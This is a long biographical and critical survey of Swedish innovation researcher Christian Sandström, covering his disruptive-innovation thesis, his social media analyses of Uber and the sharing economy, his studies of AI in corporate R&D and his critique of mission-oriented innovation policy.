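# Christian Sandström, Swedish researcher and commentator on innovation

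## Chalmers and the study of disruptive innovation, 2008 to 2017

Christian Sandström is a Swedish economist and engineer who studies what happens to companies when technology changes. He took his doctorate at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in 2010 and has since written on digital platforms, innovation policy and the politics of green industry. His early work deals with the old question of why established firms with money, skilled engineers and loyal customers often lose their markets to newcomers when a new technology arrives, sometimes even though they saw it coming.

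He spent most of these years at Chalmers. His thesis won him a three-year postdoctoral scholarship in 2011 from the Jan Wallander and Tom Hedelius foundation at Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank, according to *About Christian Sandström* on his own website. By December 2015 he also belonged to Ratio, a Stockholm research institute that studies the conditions of business and enterprise. Sandström (2015) listed himself under both institutions in *Adopting 3D Printing for manufacturing*. His connection with Jönköping International Business School (JIBS), part of Jönköping University in southern Sweden, came later. An undated profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists him as working at Chalmers and Ratio and affiliated with JIBS. His own website lists JIBS as his workplace and Ratio as his affiliation, which suggests that he changed workplaces between the two profiles.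 His JIBS staff page, *Christian Sandström*, lists him under business administration, with publications up to 2024. He was also a visiting scholar at Victoria University in New Zealand, at ETH in Switzerland and at Cambridge, with 3D printing as a research subject. Industrial engineering students at Chalmers voted him best lecturer in 2009, and the university gave him its Pedagogical Prize in 2018.

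Sandström's academic title varies between sources. The JIBS page has "Assistant Professor" in its heading and "senior lecturer" in its text, while his own website has "Senior Associate Professor". Most of the variation probably comes from translation. *Universitetslektor*, the ordinary teaching post for someone with a doctorate at a Swedish university, has no settled English equivalent, and universities translate it in all these ways. He is also called "Professor Sandström", apparently as a courtesy and not because he holds a chair.

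### Christensen's theory and the thesis

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed the theory of disruptive innovation in the 1990s, mainly from the history of computer disk drives. Earlier scholars had mostly attributed failure to what firms were unable to do, because a new technology made their skills worthless or forced them to fit the parts of a product together in an unfamiliar way. But the established disk drive makers, or incumbents, handled some very difficult engineering shifts. They lost ground to newcomers, or entrants, when smaller, simpler drives with less storage came along.

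In Christensen's explanation, a firm depends on its customers and investors for money, so it gets good at rejecting projects that those customers do not want. It reasonably turns down a small drive with little storage, because its best customers have no use for it, the market is tiny and the margins are thin. An entrant has no such customers to please, and sells the drive to people who care more about size or price. As both products improve, the incumbent's drives come to hold more than its customers need, while the entrant's drives become good enough for those same customers, who switch.

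Christensen called innovations of this kind disruptive. He called an innovation sustaining if a firm's existing customers want it. The distinction depends on who wants the innovation, so a radical invention can be sustaining and a modest one can be disruptive. His best-known advice was to put a disruptive project in a separate organisation, where it would not lose funding to projects that existing customers want.

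By 2006 Christensen was calling disruption "a business model problem, not a technology problem". Sandström (2010) set out to develop this idea in his thesis, *A revised perspective on Disruptive Innovation*. A business model is how a firm creates value for customers and earns money from it, and it involves suppliers, dealers and partners as well as buyers. But the theory of disruption had covered only whether existing customers want the new product. Sandström therefore asked whether a disruptive innovation can take hold among an incumbent's own customers and, if it does, what the business model problem is.

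Mats Magnusson supervised the work, with Henrik Berglund and Maria Elmquist as co-supervisors. Jan Jörnmark, an economic historian, suggested which industries to study. Some of the money came from Vinnova, the Swedish state's innovation agency, though Sandström later wrote critically about innovation policy.

In his thesis, Sandström changed the theory in two ways. First, he judged products by their value to the customer rather than their performance. A camera with poor image quality may still be worth more to a photographer than a good one if it saves days of waiting. Second, he treated the customer as several people with different views rather than one. A company that buys a product contains purchasers, managers and users, who have different skills and different things to lose, while installers and dealers outside the company have their own interests. Any of them can hold up a product that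 would benefit the company as a whole.

This leads to the central claim that a firm cannot change its business model alone. It can design a new product internally, but a new business model requires people over whom it has no authority to learn new skills, give up some influence or accept a different share of the gains. In Sandström's account, an incumbent can therefore be stuck even when its customers want the innovation, whereas Christensen's incumbent is held back by customers who do not want it.

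### Hasselblad, Facit and video surveillance

Hasselblad, a Swedish maker of professional cameras, became world famous when astronauts used one on the moon in 1969. In the 1980s it had about 500 employees, sales of around 600 million kronor a year and annual profits of 50 to 60 million. Sandström went through the company's internal papers and interviewed its former managers. His findings were rather different from the account in the popular press, which held that Hasselblad had slept through the digital revolution.

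In 1981 Sony showed the Mavica, a camera that stored pictures on floppy disks. Hasselblad's chief executive, Jerry Öster, thought it too poor to sell but expected electronics to replace film eventually, so he had his engineers learn the technology through other products. They built a machine that scanned film and sent the image over a telephone line. The newspaper Expressen used it at the Los Angeles Olympics in 1984 and gained about 40 minutes before going to press. A subsidiary founded in 1985 sold the successor, the Dixel, and in 1990 and 1991 it earned 20 to 25 percent of Hasselblad's total profits. Sales fell after Nikon launched a better machine in 1992.

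A digital camera was much more controversial. Öster's successor, Staffan Junel, started a digital photography division in 1993, after his managers and engineers had agreed that half their market would be digital by about 2005, which was a good forecast. A joint project with Philips produced a 6-megapixel sensor and cost Hasselblad only about 2 million kronor. By 1996 more than 20 people were working on a studio camera with a planned price of about 50,000 dollars. But marketing staff and mechanical engineers argued that Hasselblad should not put its name on a camera whose pictures were worse than film. A new owner, the bank UBS, stopped the project that year.

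The money went instead to the H1, a film camera whose film magazine could be swapped for a digital back containing an image sensor. Hasselblad did not make digital backs itself. Development began in 1998, with Fuji paying almost half the cost, and the camera came out in late 2002, years behind schedule and 150 million kronor over budget. By then wedding photographers, who were among the firm's most profitable customers, were moving to Canon, whose similar digital cameras cost 100,000 kronor less than a complete digital Hasselblad. The Shriro Group, Hasselblad's distributor for decades, bought the company in 2003 and put in money several times to keep it out of bankruptcy. It then merged Hasselblad with Imacon, a Danish maker of digital backs. In 2005, Hasselblad could sell a complete digital system of its own.

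The digital backs make the case awkward for Christensen's theory. Through most of the 1990s, several new firms sold them to owners of Hasselblad cameras for up to 15,000 dollars each. The first ones produced 4-megapixel images, while a Hasselblad picture on film corresponded to roughly 36 megapixels. They were both worse and more expensive than film, yet they sold to some of the most demanding photographers in the world.

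Studio photographers cared about more than image quality. With film, they had to send it away for developing and could not tell whether a picture had worked until it came back. With a digital back, they saw the result at once, could take as many pictures as they needed at almost no extra cost, and could edit and send them. Sandström (2011), in *High-end disruptive technologies with an inferior performance*, describes these customers as accepting lower image quality in order to get rid of film. An amateur who used a few rolls a year would have saved very little. Digital technology also tends to start out expensive and then get cheaper quickly, so the first buyers are likely to be those who save the most by using it. Sandström (2010), in *Hasselblad and the shift to digital imaging*, describes the same route in general terms, from high-end niches into the mainstream.

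Hasselblad's customers wanted digital equipment and bought it from other companies. Sandström attributes this to the company's relationship with its customers, which rested on superb image quality and left it unwilling to offer them anything else. This is plausible, but there were other causes in the same years. The firm was small, its engineers knew mechanics better than electronics, and UBS wanted quick returns. If the H1 had arrived in 1998, as one of its developers wished, it would have had four good years of sales.

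Sandström has drawn two different conclusions from the Hasselblad case. In 2009, writing with Magnusson and Jörnmark, he argued that the company's exacting customers demanded more of digital cameras than amateurs did, which gave makers of cheaper cameras more room to experiment. In his thesis a year later, he argued that such customers can demand less of a new technology because it saves them money elsewhere. Perhaps studio and wedding photographers had different needs.

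In the 1990s, Hasselblad's managers repeatedly warned each other not to become "a new Facit". Facit made typewriters, mechanical calculators and other office machines, and after nearly 50 years of growth it came close to bankruptcy in 1971 and 1972. Sandström spent two weeks in the company's archives in Åtvidaberg and interviewed some of its former directors. He thinks the standard explanation, that electronics made Facit's mechanical skills worthless, is incomplete.

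Electronic calculators began as large, expensive machines for the military and big research facilities. When the price had fallen far enough for offices, Facit bought them from the Japanese firm Sharp, gave them a new design and sold them under its own name. This worked fairly well from 1965 to 1970. Facit lacked the technology, but its sales force knew the customers, and electronic desk calculators sold in much the same way as mechanical ones. When the pocket calculator arrived, prices collapsed and bookshops and discount stores took over the selling. Facit's sales organisation, built for small volumes and close ties to professional users, lost most of its value. The timing fits the argument, since Facit had lacked electronics skills all along and the collaboration with Sharp soured when the sales channels changed. Whether Facit's fall counts as disruption in Christensen's sense is open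 to dispute, and Sandström and Jörnmark argued about it in 2007 without settling it.

In the third case, which was still under way when he wrote, video surveillance was moving from analogue closed-circuit television to cameras that send digital video over a computer network. The new cameras cost more and at first gave a worse picture, but they were easier to install and cheaper to maintain, and customers could connect them to their existing networks.

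The obstacle was inside the customer's organisation, where network cameras made surveillance a computing matter and shifted influence from the security manager to the IT manager. Security managers were therefore sceptical, and installers of analogue systems did not know how to set up the new cameras. The entrant that Sandström studied approached IT departments instead and emphasised the total cost of owning a system, not the price of a camera. Incumbents had spent years selling to security departments and found it hard to bypass them. By September 2010 about 30 percent of the market had switched to network cameras and incumbents were losing share. Sandström expected entrants to keep dominating the transition.

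A smaller case in the thesis shows how a firm can respond to such resistance. A maker of incontinence products launched a diaper that was better value overall but required a different way of working. It sold poorly at first because purchasers in care homes and hospitals did not see the wider savings and caregivers did not know how to use it. The company then offered the management better care at a lower total cost and trained the caregivers. Sales eventually grew rapidly.

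A handful of cases like these can prove quite a lot about the first question of the thesis. If the theory holds that disruptive products start among new or low-end customers, one well-documented exception is enough to show that they need not, and the digital backs are a good one. The cases also show step by step how resistance works, which a table of market shares would not show.

The case studies don't show how common any of this is. Sandström picked cases because they bore on the theory and went back to those that looked interesting, which is a sensible way to develop an idea but not to test it. He spoke mostly to the innovating firms and much less to their customers and dealers, which is a real gap in a thesis about networks. He also didn't study in the same depth an incumbent that did well in the shift to digital photography, such as Canon or Nikon, and without that comparison it is hard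 to tell which of Hasselblad's problems harmed the company. Sandström acknowledges much of this in the thesis, and also mentions research on consumer durables and office products in which large incumbents did better than the famous failures suggest.

Christensen's version predicts fairly precisely that disruption will start at the cheap end of the market or among people who do not yet buy. The broader theory allows a disruptive product to start at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, so it no longer helps predict where disruption will begin. Sandström accepts that his version is less simple and harder to turn into a framework, and suggests keeping the original for consumer products that cause little change around them.

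### Later papers

With Berglund and Magnusson, Sandström developed the theoretical part of the argument in "Symmetric assumptions in the theory of disruptive innovation". Chalmers' publication list, *Christian Sandström*, dates the paper to 2014, while his own list, *Research*, gives 2015 for the same journal issue. The idea goes back to his thesis. Christensen's theory assumes that an incumbent is full of people competing for resources, but treats the customer as a single actor with one will. A symmetric theory makes the same assumption about both. In the thesis, Sandström compares this with public choice theory, in which economists began to assume that politicians and officials follow their own interests, just as buyers and sellers do.

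The change matters for the advice that managers get. If customers are united, a firm's only way out is to escape them by setting up a separate organisation. If customers disagree with one another, the firm can look for allies among them. This is a logical argument, not evidence of how often the approach works.

Sandström's 2017 paper with Berglund, *A New Perspective on the Innovator's Dilemma*, focused on entrants rather than incumbents. Other researchers had explained entrants' success by their skills or their greater willingness to invest in the new technology. Sandström and Berglund added that entrants may also have stronger reasons to build the market, by persuading customers to change their habits and bringing partners together around the product. An incumbent has less to gain from this because it already has a market that works. The argument fits well with the thesis, where other people's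 habits are the main obstacle. However, its evidence comes from the shift to network cameras, which had helped to suggest the idea, so the paper extends the theory more than it tests it.

The hearing aid study comes closer to a test, because the expected upheaval did not happen. Around 2013, consultants at McKinsey and others were predicting that 3D printing would disrupt manufacturing. Hearing aids were a good place to check, since that industry had already switched to 3D printing. Sandström (2016) followed the industry from 1989 to 2008 in *The non-disruptive emergence of an ecosystem for 3D Printing*. Firms that moved early had trouble choosing printers, and all of them had to learn new skills. But Ratio's *Is 3D Printing a Disruptive Technology?*, a summary of his related paper on the industry, reports that no new firms entered the market as a result and that the leading firms stayed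 the same.

A likely reason 3D printing did little harm to incumbent hearing aid makers is that it changed how they made the product but left the relations around it mostly unchanged. Under the thesis, a new technology should do incumbents little harm in such a case. It is less likely that the technology was too unimportant to harm them, since *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade*, a World Bank paper that looked at hearing aids, estimated that 3D printing raised trade by 58 percent over nearly a decade. Hearing aids are only one industry, though, and a theory that locates the danger in a firm's outside relations needs more cases where those relations did not change.

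## Digital platforms and AI in companies, 2014 to 2024

In his thesis, Sandström traced the troubles of established firms to the people around a product. From 2014 he also looked at the role of an industry's rules. A newcomer can win customers with something better or cheaper, but it can also get the rules changed, or work around them until they change. Scholars call such rule-changing institutional entrepreneurship, using "institutions" to mean the laws, norms and habits that govern a market.

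His main partner in this work was Christofer Laurell, a marketing researcher interested in the pressure social media put on companies. They published their first joint paper on entrants as institutional entrepreneurs in 2014. By February 2018 both belonged to the Media Management and Transformation Centre at JIBS, Laurell as assistant professor and Sandström as research fellow.

### Reading conflicts from social media

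Laurell and Sandström adapted social media analytics to the study of innovation. The researchers choose a keyword, such as a company's name, and a commercial service collects public posts containing it over some weeks or months. They discard irrelevant posts and read a first batch to draw up a list of categories based on the topics people discuss. Then they assign each post in the collection to a category and count the posts in each. People write these posts for their own reasons and as events unfold, so the researchers don't have to rely on what managers remember decades later, as Sandström partly did when he studied Hasselblad.

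Christensen and colleagues argued in 2015 that Uber did not meet the criteria for a disruptive innovation, yet the company was causing trouble for taxi firms and regulators. In *Analysing Uber in social media*, Laurell and Sandström (2016) asked whether the public saw Uber mainly as a new technology or as a challenge to the rules.

Laurell and Sandström collected posts from 16 June to 16 August 2015 that contained the word "Uber" and were written in Swedish, or in English by Swedish users. Of the 6,550 posts, 1,680 were about something else. About 91 percent of the remaining 4,870 came from Twitter. They identified four themes from the first 1,000 posts. They classed posts about Uber's service, alone or compared with its competitors, as technological disruption, and posts about the taxi trade or society at large as institutional disruption.

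| Subject of the post | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber alone (plus 104 advertisements) | 369 | 1,642 | 410 |
| Uber against its competitors | 127 | 29 | 11 |
| Change in the taxi trade | 71 | 1,161 | 68 |
| Effects on society | 407 | 9 | 462 |

They concluded that people saw Uber mainly as an institutional disruption. Of the posts, 44.7 percent dealt with the taxi trade or society, while 21.6 percent dealt with the value of the service. They therefore thought it mattered less whether Uber fitted Christensen's definition.

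The comparison is lopsided, though, because the 21.6 percent figure excludes the 1,642 neutral posts about Uber but includes the 1,161 neutral posts about the taxi trade. If every post is counted, technology has the largest share, at 55.3 percent. Without any neutral posts, the result is nearly a tie, 1,021 against 1,008, and the larger number includes the advertisements.

There is some reason to treat the two groups differently, because someone who writes "Gonna take an uber" expresses no opinion about the technology, while a neutral remark about how taxis are changing is at least about the change. But the categories overlap. One post that Laurell and Sandström quote from the debate over the taxi trade comments on price, calling Uber "a cheaper alternative to taxi". Their data support the weaker claim that the argument over rules was about as prominent as the service itself.

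Twitter users who compared Uber with other taxi companies preferred it by 127 to 11, but those who wrote about its effects on society split 407 to 462. A person could like the cheap ride and still worry about drivers' pay or unreported income. The sample doesn't show how common this was among Swedes in general, since Twitter users aren't representative of taxi passengers.

According to a Jönköping University news item from February 2018, the article was the most read in its journal over the preceding twelve months. Laurell and Sandström then studied the wider "sharing economy", in which people rent out, lend or sell things and services through online platforms. In *The sharing economy in social media* (2017), they found commercial and non-commercial practices side by side in Sweden, and unresolved questions about taxation and regulation. In *Digital Disruption beyond Uber and Airbnb*, Geissinger,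 Laurell and Sandström (2020) counted 165 participants in 17 sectors, many of them in fields such as clothing and food delivery that had received little attention.

The answer also depended heavily on the medium. In *Comparing coverage of disruptive change in social and traditional media*, Laurell and Sandström found that traditional media concentrated on how two sharing-economy entrants affected society and their industries, while social media posts about them were mostly favourable. They suggested that social media may speed up an entrant's growth and leave incumbents less time to respond. That is possible, but favourable posts may instead be a result of growth. The finding also fits poorly with the Uber study, where positive and negative posts were about equally common.

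Other papers in *Research*, his publication list, apply the method to crowdfunding, cryptocurrencies and the obstacles to adopting virtual reality. A 2021 paper with Laurell covers Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and regulators' scrutiny of self-driving technology. It presents social media analytics as a tool companies themselves can use to look beyond their own organisation and anticipate future developments.

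### Comvik and the telephone monopoly

Sandström also returned to the archives to study an earlier fight over rules. *Introducing the inverted Icarus paradox in business history* (Eriksson, Lakomaa and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with three co-authors, examines how Comvik, a small private mobile telephone company, prevailed over Televerket, the Swedish state's telephone monopoly, between 1980 and 1990. He and his co-authors coded archive material in a relational database, a more systematic method than his reading of company papers for the thesis.

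Comvik had fewer resources and a weak market position, but it won in what the authors call the non-market domain, meaning politics and public opinion. People saw the conflict as David against Goliath and sympathised with Comvik. Televerket could not use its strengths and political connections, presumably because any show of force would have confirmed that view.

The title refers to the Icarus paradox, an older idea in management research that success makes an organisation overconfident and brings it down. In the inverted version, an organisation's size is a handicap even if it isn't overconfident. This adds to Sandström's earlier account of why incumbents get stuck, in which Hasselblad was held back by its ties to its customers. Televerket's problem was how it looked to people who might not have been choosing between the two companies.

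The Comvik case alone can't establish how much public sympathy mattered. Several governments began to open their telephone markets in the 1980s, which would have helped Comvik even if nobody had liked it. Challengers also aren't always seen as underdogs. Uber was a rich foreign company when it came to Sweden, and the posts about its effects on society were almost evenly divided.

### Artificial intelligence in research and development

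Sandström's work on AI was part of AI and Industrial Dynamics, a Jönköping University project that ran from 2021 to 2024 with money from the KK Foundation, a Swedish research funder. The partner companies were Husqvarna, Combitech, Fagerhults Belysning, Siemens Energy and Bufab. Jönköping University's *Effects on industry and competition* lists the research team as Sandström and Prince Chacko Johnson, a doctoral student who had trained as an electronics engineer in India.

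The project's researchers asked whether AI would favour established companies or new ones, whether jobs would disappear or change, and whether companies would use AI to improve what they already sold or to create something new. They planned to begin by building large databases of media articles and coding them, with special attention to research and development.

A paper from 2022 follows this plan closely and addresses the last two questions. Johnson's doctoral thesis, defended in October 2025, also came out of the work. The AI research on Sandström's publication list concerns the technology's use in companies. The list has no paper on whether AI favours incumbents or entrants, the question closest to his earlier research. The project was part of a larger programme. Jönköping University's *AFAIR*, which describes that programme up to 2028, still lists him as a project leader, although by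 his own account he left JIBS on 31 December 2024.

For *Digital innovation and the effects of artificial intelligence on firms' research and development* (2022), Johnson, Laurell and colleagues used an international news database to collect 956 articles from 122 newspapers, all published in 2020. They coded each article's statements about the use of AI in research and development.

The coding separated automation, where AI does a task in place of people, from augmentation, where it helps people do the task. A program that suggests promising molecules to a chemist would be augmentation, and one that runs tests without a technician would be automation. The coding also separated exploration, which is research aimed at new products and markets, from exploitation, which is research that improves what a firm already sells. The molecule program could serve either purpose, depending on whether the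 company wants a new drug or a cheaper way to make an old one.

Augmentation accounted for 55 percent of the material and automation for 11 percent. Exploration accounted for 64 percent and exploitation for 5 percent. Automation was more common in government, information and communication technology, and technology and software. Johnson and his co-authors concluded that companies used AI in research mainly to reach new markets and support their staff, and that AI did not seem to be causing job losses within research and development.

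The conclusion about jobs goes further than newspaper articles can support. Journalists write about the laboratory AI systems they find interesting, often with the company's help. A new drug or material makes a better story than a slightly cheaper production process, so newspapers tend to report exploration. Companies also have good reasons to talk about AI that helps their researchers and to keep quiet about AI that replaces them. The articles alone can't show how much of the large gap between the categories comes from this selective reporting. Employment figures for research departments would have tested the conclusion more directly.

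Johnson's thesis gives further reason for caution. He studied annual reports and other public documents from large Swedish companies, including ABB, Volvo Group, Sandvik and Epiroc, along with thousands of articles about AI. In Jönköping University's *Prince Chacko Johnson, PhD in Business Administration* (2025), he describes three ways of adapting. Some companies use AI mainly to meet legal and reporting requirements, others adopt it to keep up with competitors, and a smaller group tries to influence the rules. In Jönköping University's *AI strategies are shaped by social expectations* (2025), he also emphasises the gap between how companies talk about digital change and how it happens in practice. If that gap is wide, it is risky to infer what companies do by counting what newspapers say about them.

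The two main categories, augmentation and automation, are also hard to keep apart. In *Newly published article explores the tension between augmentation and automation through AI*, the Stockholm School of Economics presents the argument that augmentation "cannot be neatly separated from automation". Suppose a tool makes ten researchers a quarter more productive. This is augmentation, because nobody has lost a task to a machine, but eight researchers can now do the work of ten. Whether the company dismisses two of them or takes on more projects depends on how much research it wants, so even an accurate count of augmentation would not show what happens to jobs.

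The articles are from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and describe systems much more limited than today's. By 2026 AI agents could carry out some research tasks from start to finish, particularly in software and mathematics. The paper may well be right about how companies used AI in 2020 but a poor guide to how they use it now. In hindsight, its breakdown by sector deserves more attention than the average, because software was already among the fields where automation was more common.

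### Hiring in Swedish firms

Better evidence on jobs has come from other researchers. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs*, Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues (2025) studied a programme in which the innovation agency Vinnova gave small and medium-sized firms up to 500,000 kronor for a first AI project. Vinnova made the awards in 2019 and 2020, and funded fewer than a third of applicants. Firms that adopt AI tend to differ from other firms to begin with, so the rejected applicants, which had also wanted to start an AI project, are a better comparison than firms in general.

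The researchers compared the two groups with a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. It gives more weight to the rejected firms and the earlier years that best match how the successful firms were developing before the award. If the groups diverge after the award, the grant is a likely cause.

Five years after the award, the successful firms were 24 percentage points more likely than the rejected firms to advertise a job. The increase was larger for office and professional jobs and for occupations that often require AI skills, but manual jobs saw no increase. The number of employees did not change by a statistically detectable amount. Hellsten and colleagues suggest that firms had trouble finding people with the right skills or needed to make other investments before they could expand.

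Like the 2022 paper, this study found no visible job losses from AI, and it used job advertisements and employment registers instead of press coverage. It does not confirm the earlier paper, however. It covers whole firms, most of them small, and does not single out research staff. A grant of this size would barely pay one employee for a year, so its effect on total employment could easily be too small to detect. The job advertisements run to 2024, so they cover only the first years of generative AI. Finding out whether AI is replacing researchers would require similar records from 2025 and 2026 for research departments, including large ones.

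## The critique of state-led innovation policy, 2014 to 2026

In his company studies, Sandström describes the state mostly as a monopolist or a regulator. From 2014 he also wrote about it as a sponsor of innovation. He has usually concluded that governments are poor at choosing what to sponsor and should concentrate on making it easier for companies to start and compete.

### Where Swedish innovations came from

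Sandström began his critique with *Var skapades Sveriges 100 främsta innovationer?* ("Where were Sweden's 100 leading innovations created?"), a 2014 report for the Stockholm think tank Reforminstitutet. He sorted 100 inventions by where the inventor worked while most of the development took place. Company employees accounted for 47 percent, independent inventors for 33 percent, and universities and research institutes for 20 percent.

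The list runs from a mechanical joint of 1690 to Spotify in 2006, and includes dynamite, the zip fastener and peppermint rock. When Sandström presented the report in August 2014, he named the Swedish Inventors' Association and a Stockholm inventors' circle as the list's source. The association also paid for the study, which is awkward because one of the main findings suited the association. Independent inventors had apparently become more important, as they accounted for 45 percent of the 20 innovations from 1981 to 2006 and 25 percent of the previous 20, a difference of four innovations.

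Sorting the innovations took some judgement. Victor Hasselblad counts as an independent inventor although he had inherited a business, and the ulcer drug Losec and the AXE telephone exchange each appear twice under companies. Correcting these entries would barely change the shares. A bigger problem is that the list covers few innovations. It has 26 entries from 1970 to 2007, a period for which Sjöö, Taalbi and colleagues (2014) built a database of more than 4,000 significant Swedish innovations.

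Sandström concluded that innovation policy should put companies and inventors before universities. Earlier studies had found an even smaller role for universities, attributing about 6 percent of Swedish patents to them. But an inventor's workplace doesn't show where the underlying science came from or who paid for it. For example, university researchers developed the local anaesthetic Xylocain, and the drug company Astra bought the patent and brought it to market. Universities accounted for about half of the medical innovations on the list.

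The later paper *Public policy for academic entrepreneurship initiatives* (2018) deals better with this division of labour. Sandström wrote it with Karl Wennberg, a professor at the Stockholm School of Economics who studies entrepreneurship and education, and two others. They reviewed 166 studies of incubators, technology transfer and other efforts to turn research into businesses, and found conflicting goals and weak incentives for both universities and academics. They suggested contract research, licensing, consulting and more movement of researchers between jobs as better ways to get knowledge out of universities. On this view, universities can matter a great deal to innovation without founding many companies.

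### The entrepreneurial state

The larger dispute is with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. Economists have long accepted Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that companies invest too little in research because others can copy the results, which gives governments a reason to fund some of it. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mazzucato argues that governments have done far more than fill this gap. American public agencies funded the early work behind the internet, GPS and touch screens, which Apple later combined in the iPhone. Public money also supported aviation, nuclear energy, biotechnology and nanotechnology when private investors found them too uncertain. She calls a state that takes such risks entrepreneurial, and thinks it should steer innovation deliberately and share in the profits.

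Mazzucato's later work developed this into mission-oriented innovation policy, in which a government sets a goal for society, like landing on the moon, and directs research and investment towards it. She wants officials to have many projects pursue that goal, some of which will fail, rather than pick one company in advance. She advised the European Union's research commissioner, and in 2019 the Commission launched missions on cancer, climate change, oceans, cities and soil.

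Nils Karlson of Ratio joined Sandström and Wennberg in a reply, *Bureaucrats or Markets in Innovation Policy?* (2021). They object that Mazzucato confuses invention with innovation. The components of the iPhone existed, but somebody still had to discover in the market that people would pay for a phone that combined them. They also describe her evidence as anecdotes, some with factual errors, and point out that she does not weigh the benefits of public projects against their costs.

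The point about the iPhone is correct, but Mazzucato could accept it, since she doesn't deny that Apple made the phone. The disagreement is over what would have happened without the public money. If companies would have developed GPS a few years later anyway, the state deserves much less credit than she gives it. Neither a history of successful projects nor evidence of Apple's skill can show whether they would have.

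Karlson and colleagues then argue that a market failure is not enough to justify intervention, because governments fail too. Knowledge about customers, production and business opportunities is spread among millions of people and changes all the time, so officials can't collect it, and nobody has measured how large the supposed shortfall in research is. Incentives are another problem, because politicians want to look decisive, agencies want larger budgets, and companies learn to apply for grants instead of improving their products. Spain's support for solar and wind power was so generous that the government had to withdraw its long-term promises.

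Karlson and colleagues' evidence on actual programmes is mixed. Israeli research grants had positive effects in small firms and negative ones in large firms. A 2000 study suggested that an American programme for small firms displaced private money, but a 2017 study found that the same programme made energy firms more innovative. Swedish incubators did not raise their firms' sales, though the firms' chief executives patented more. Karlson and colleagues conclude that targeted support mostly fails and that the state should secure free and competitive markets. The results fit at least as well with the milder conclusion that some programmes work, many don't, and it is hard to know beforehand which will. Most of this research concerns grants, tax credits and business advice, and has little bearing on the large American research programmes that Mazzucato writes about.

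What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local growth, is more favourable to innovation policy in *The impact of innovation policy is positive*. It also finds that programmes aimed at particular production sectors do slightly worse, which supports Sandström's side, and that the effects on local growth are uncertain. These findings rest on fairly few studies.

Wennberg and Sandström gathered more critics in an edited volume, *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State* (2022). Its theoretical chapters cover subjects such as ownership and digital platforms, and one dismisses missions as a "pipe dream" of innovation without entrepreneurship. The volume also includes an English version of a Swedish study that is probably the most original evidence in this debate.

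### Who evaluates the programmes

Sandström, Wennberg and the political scientist Elias Collin studied how anyone knows whether Swedish innovation policy works. They took a random sample of 110 evaluations from 241 on the websites of Vinnova, the Swedish Energy Agency and two other agencies. Their Swedish version, *Utvärderingar av näringspolitik* (2021), dates the evaluations to 2009–2019, but the English version, *Evaluating Evaluations of Innovation Policy* (2022), dates them to 2005–2019.

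Two research assistants coded each evaluation by author, method, data and verdict. The last column of the table shows how many evaluations used a counterfactual method, which estimates what would have happened without the programme. The study of Vinnova's AI grants used such a method.

| Evaluator | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 45 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
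| Other public agencies | 11 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Researchers | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| The agency itself | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Consultants gave a positive verdict in 80 percent of their evaluations and never a negative one, while all other evaluators combined were positive in 41 percent. The gap remained after Collin and colleagues accounted for differences in method, data and type of programme. Consultants were even more likely to give a positive verdict than agencies evaluating themselves. Their odds of doing so were nine times as high, though the exact figure means little because there were only eight self-evaluations.

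Collin and colleagues coded how each evaluation was funded but published no breakdown. They describe agencies hiring consultants through public tenders, and they think consultants write favourable evaluations to win the next contract. They also consider that agencies may give consultants the programmes that are already going well, and that an audit body has its own reasons to find fault. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and in the English version they acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect.

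Weak methods alone do not seem to explain the praise. Purely qualitative evaluations, such as those based on interviews, were less likely to be positive than mixed-method evaluations. The English text states the opposite, apparently because the regression table was misread.

Eight researchers, including Wennberg, raised the issue in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *The government's purchased evaluations are unreliable*, they wrote that more than 90 percent of the authorities' own evaluations lacked scientific quality. The study did not grade quality as such, so the figure probably comes from its count of evaluations that did not use a counterfactual method. That was 99 of the 110 evaluations, or exactly 90 percent. Excluding evaluations by other public agencies, it was 77 of 79, or 97 percent.

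Whether that makes an evaluation unscientific depends on its purpose. Many of these were mid-term reviews, and interviews are a good way to find out whether a programme handles applications well, though not whether it made firms grow. Tillväxtanalys, the government's agency for growth policy analysis, found that evaluations of Sweden's strategic innovation programmes were well executed as studies of process, but that the evidence for the effects they reported was weak. The Swedish National Audit Office had been harsher in 2020, finding that only 2 of the 37 evaluations it examined met all three of its basic requirements.

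This part of the critique is well supported, though a poorly done evaluation doesn't show whether the programme worked. Tillväxtanalys still wants innovation policy to stay open to different approaches, and expects some of them to fail. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mazzucato and Rosie Collington also criticise the use of consultants, arguing that governments lose the ability to do work themselves when they hand it to consulting firms. Unlike Sandström, who wants a less ambitious state, Mazzucato wants a more capable one.

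### Forty-nine missions

Sandström and Wennberg next looked for evidence on missions themselves, with Maral Batbaatar and Johan P. Larsson. Most of the papers they found were purely conceptual. *The State of the Entrepreneurial State* (Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 28 that contained data, which cover 49 missions. A longer version, *How Fares the Entrepreneurial State?* (Batbaatar and colleagues), covers 30 papers and 51 missions and reaches the same conclusions.

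Of the 49 missions, 59 percent were still under way, 33 percent had succeeded and 8 percent had failed. About 16 of the 20 finished missions, or 80 percent, had therefore succeeded, which seems to support Mazzucato's position.

Batbaatar and colleagues have good reasons to distrust their count of successes. They coded success from the descriptions in the papers, and researchers tend to write about missions that survived and became famous. Some projects were labelled missions only in retrospect. The successes include the Green Revolution, which raised harvests in Mexico and southern Asia, but the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations ran it, so it is odd evidence for an entrepreneurial state. Only 25 of the missions had a deadline, and at least four overran their original date. Few met the OECD's definition of a mission, which requires measurable, ambitious and time-bound targets.

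None of the 49 had a cost-benefit analysis or an estimate of opportunity cost, which is what the same money and labour would have produced elsewhere. If a government built a fast train that ran on time but spent more than the train was worth, the project would still count as a success in the studies behind the 80 percent figure.

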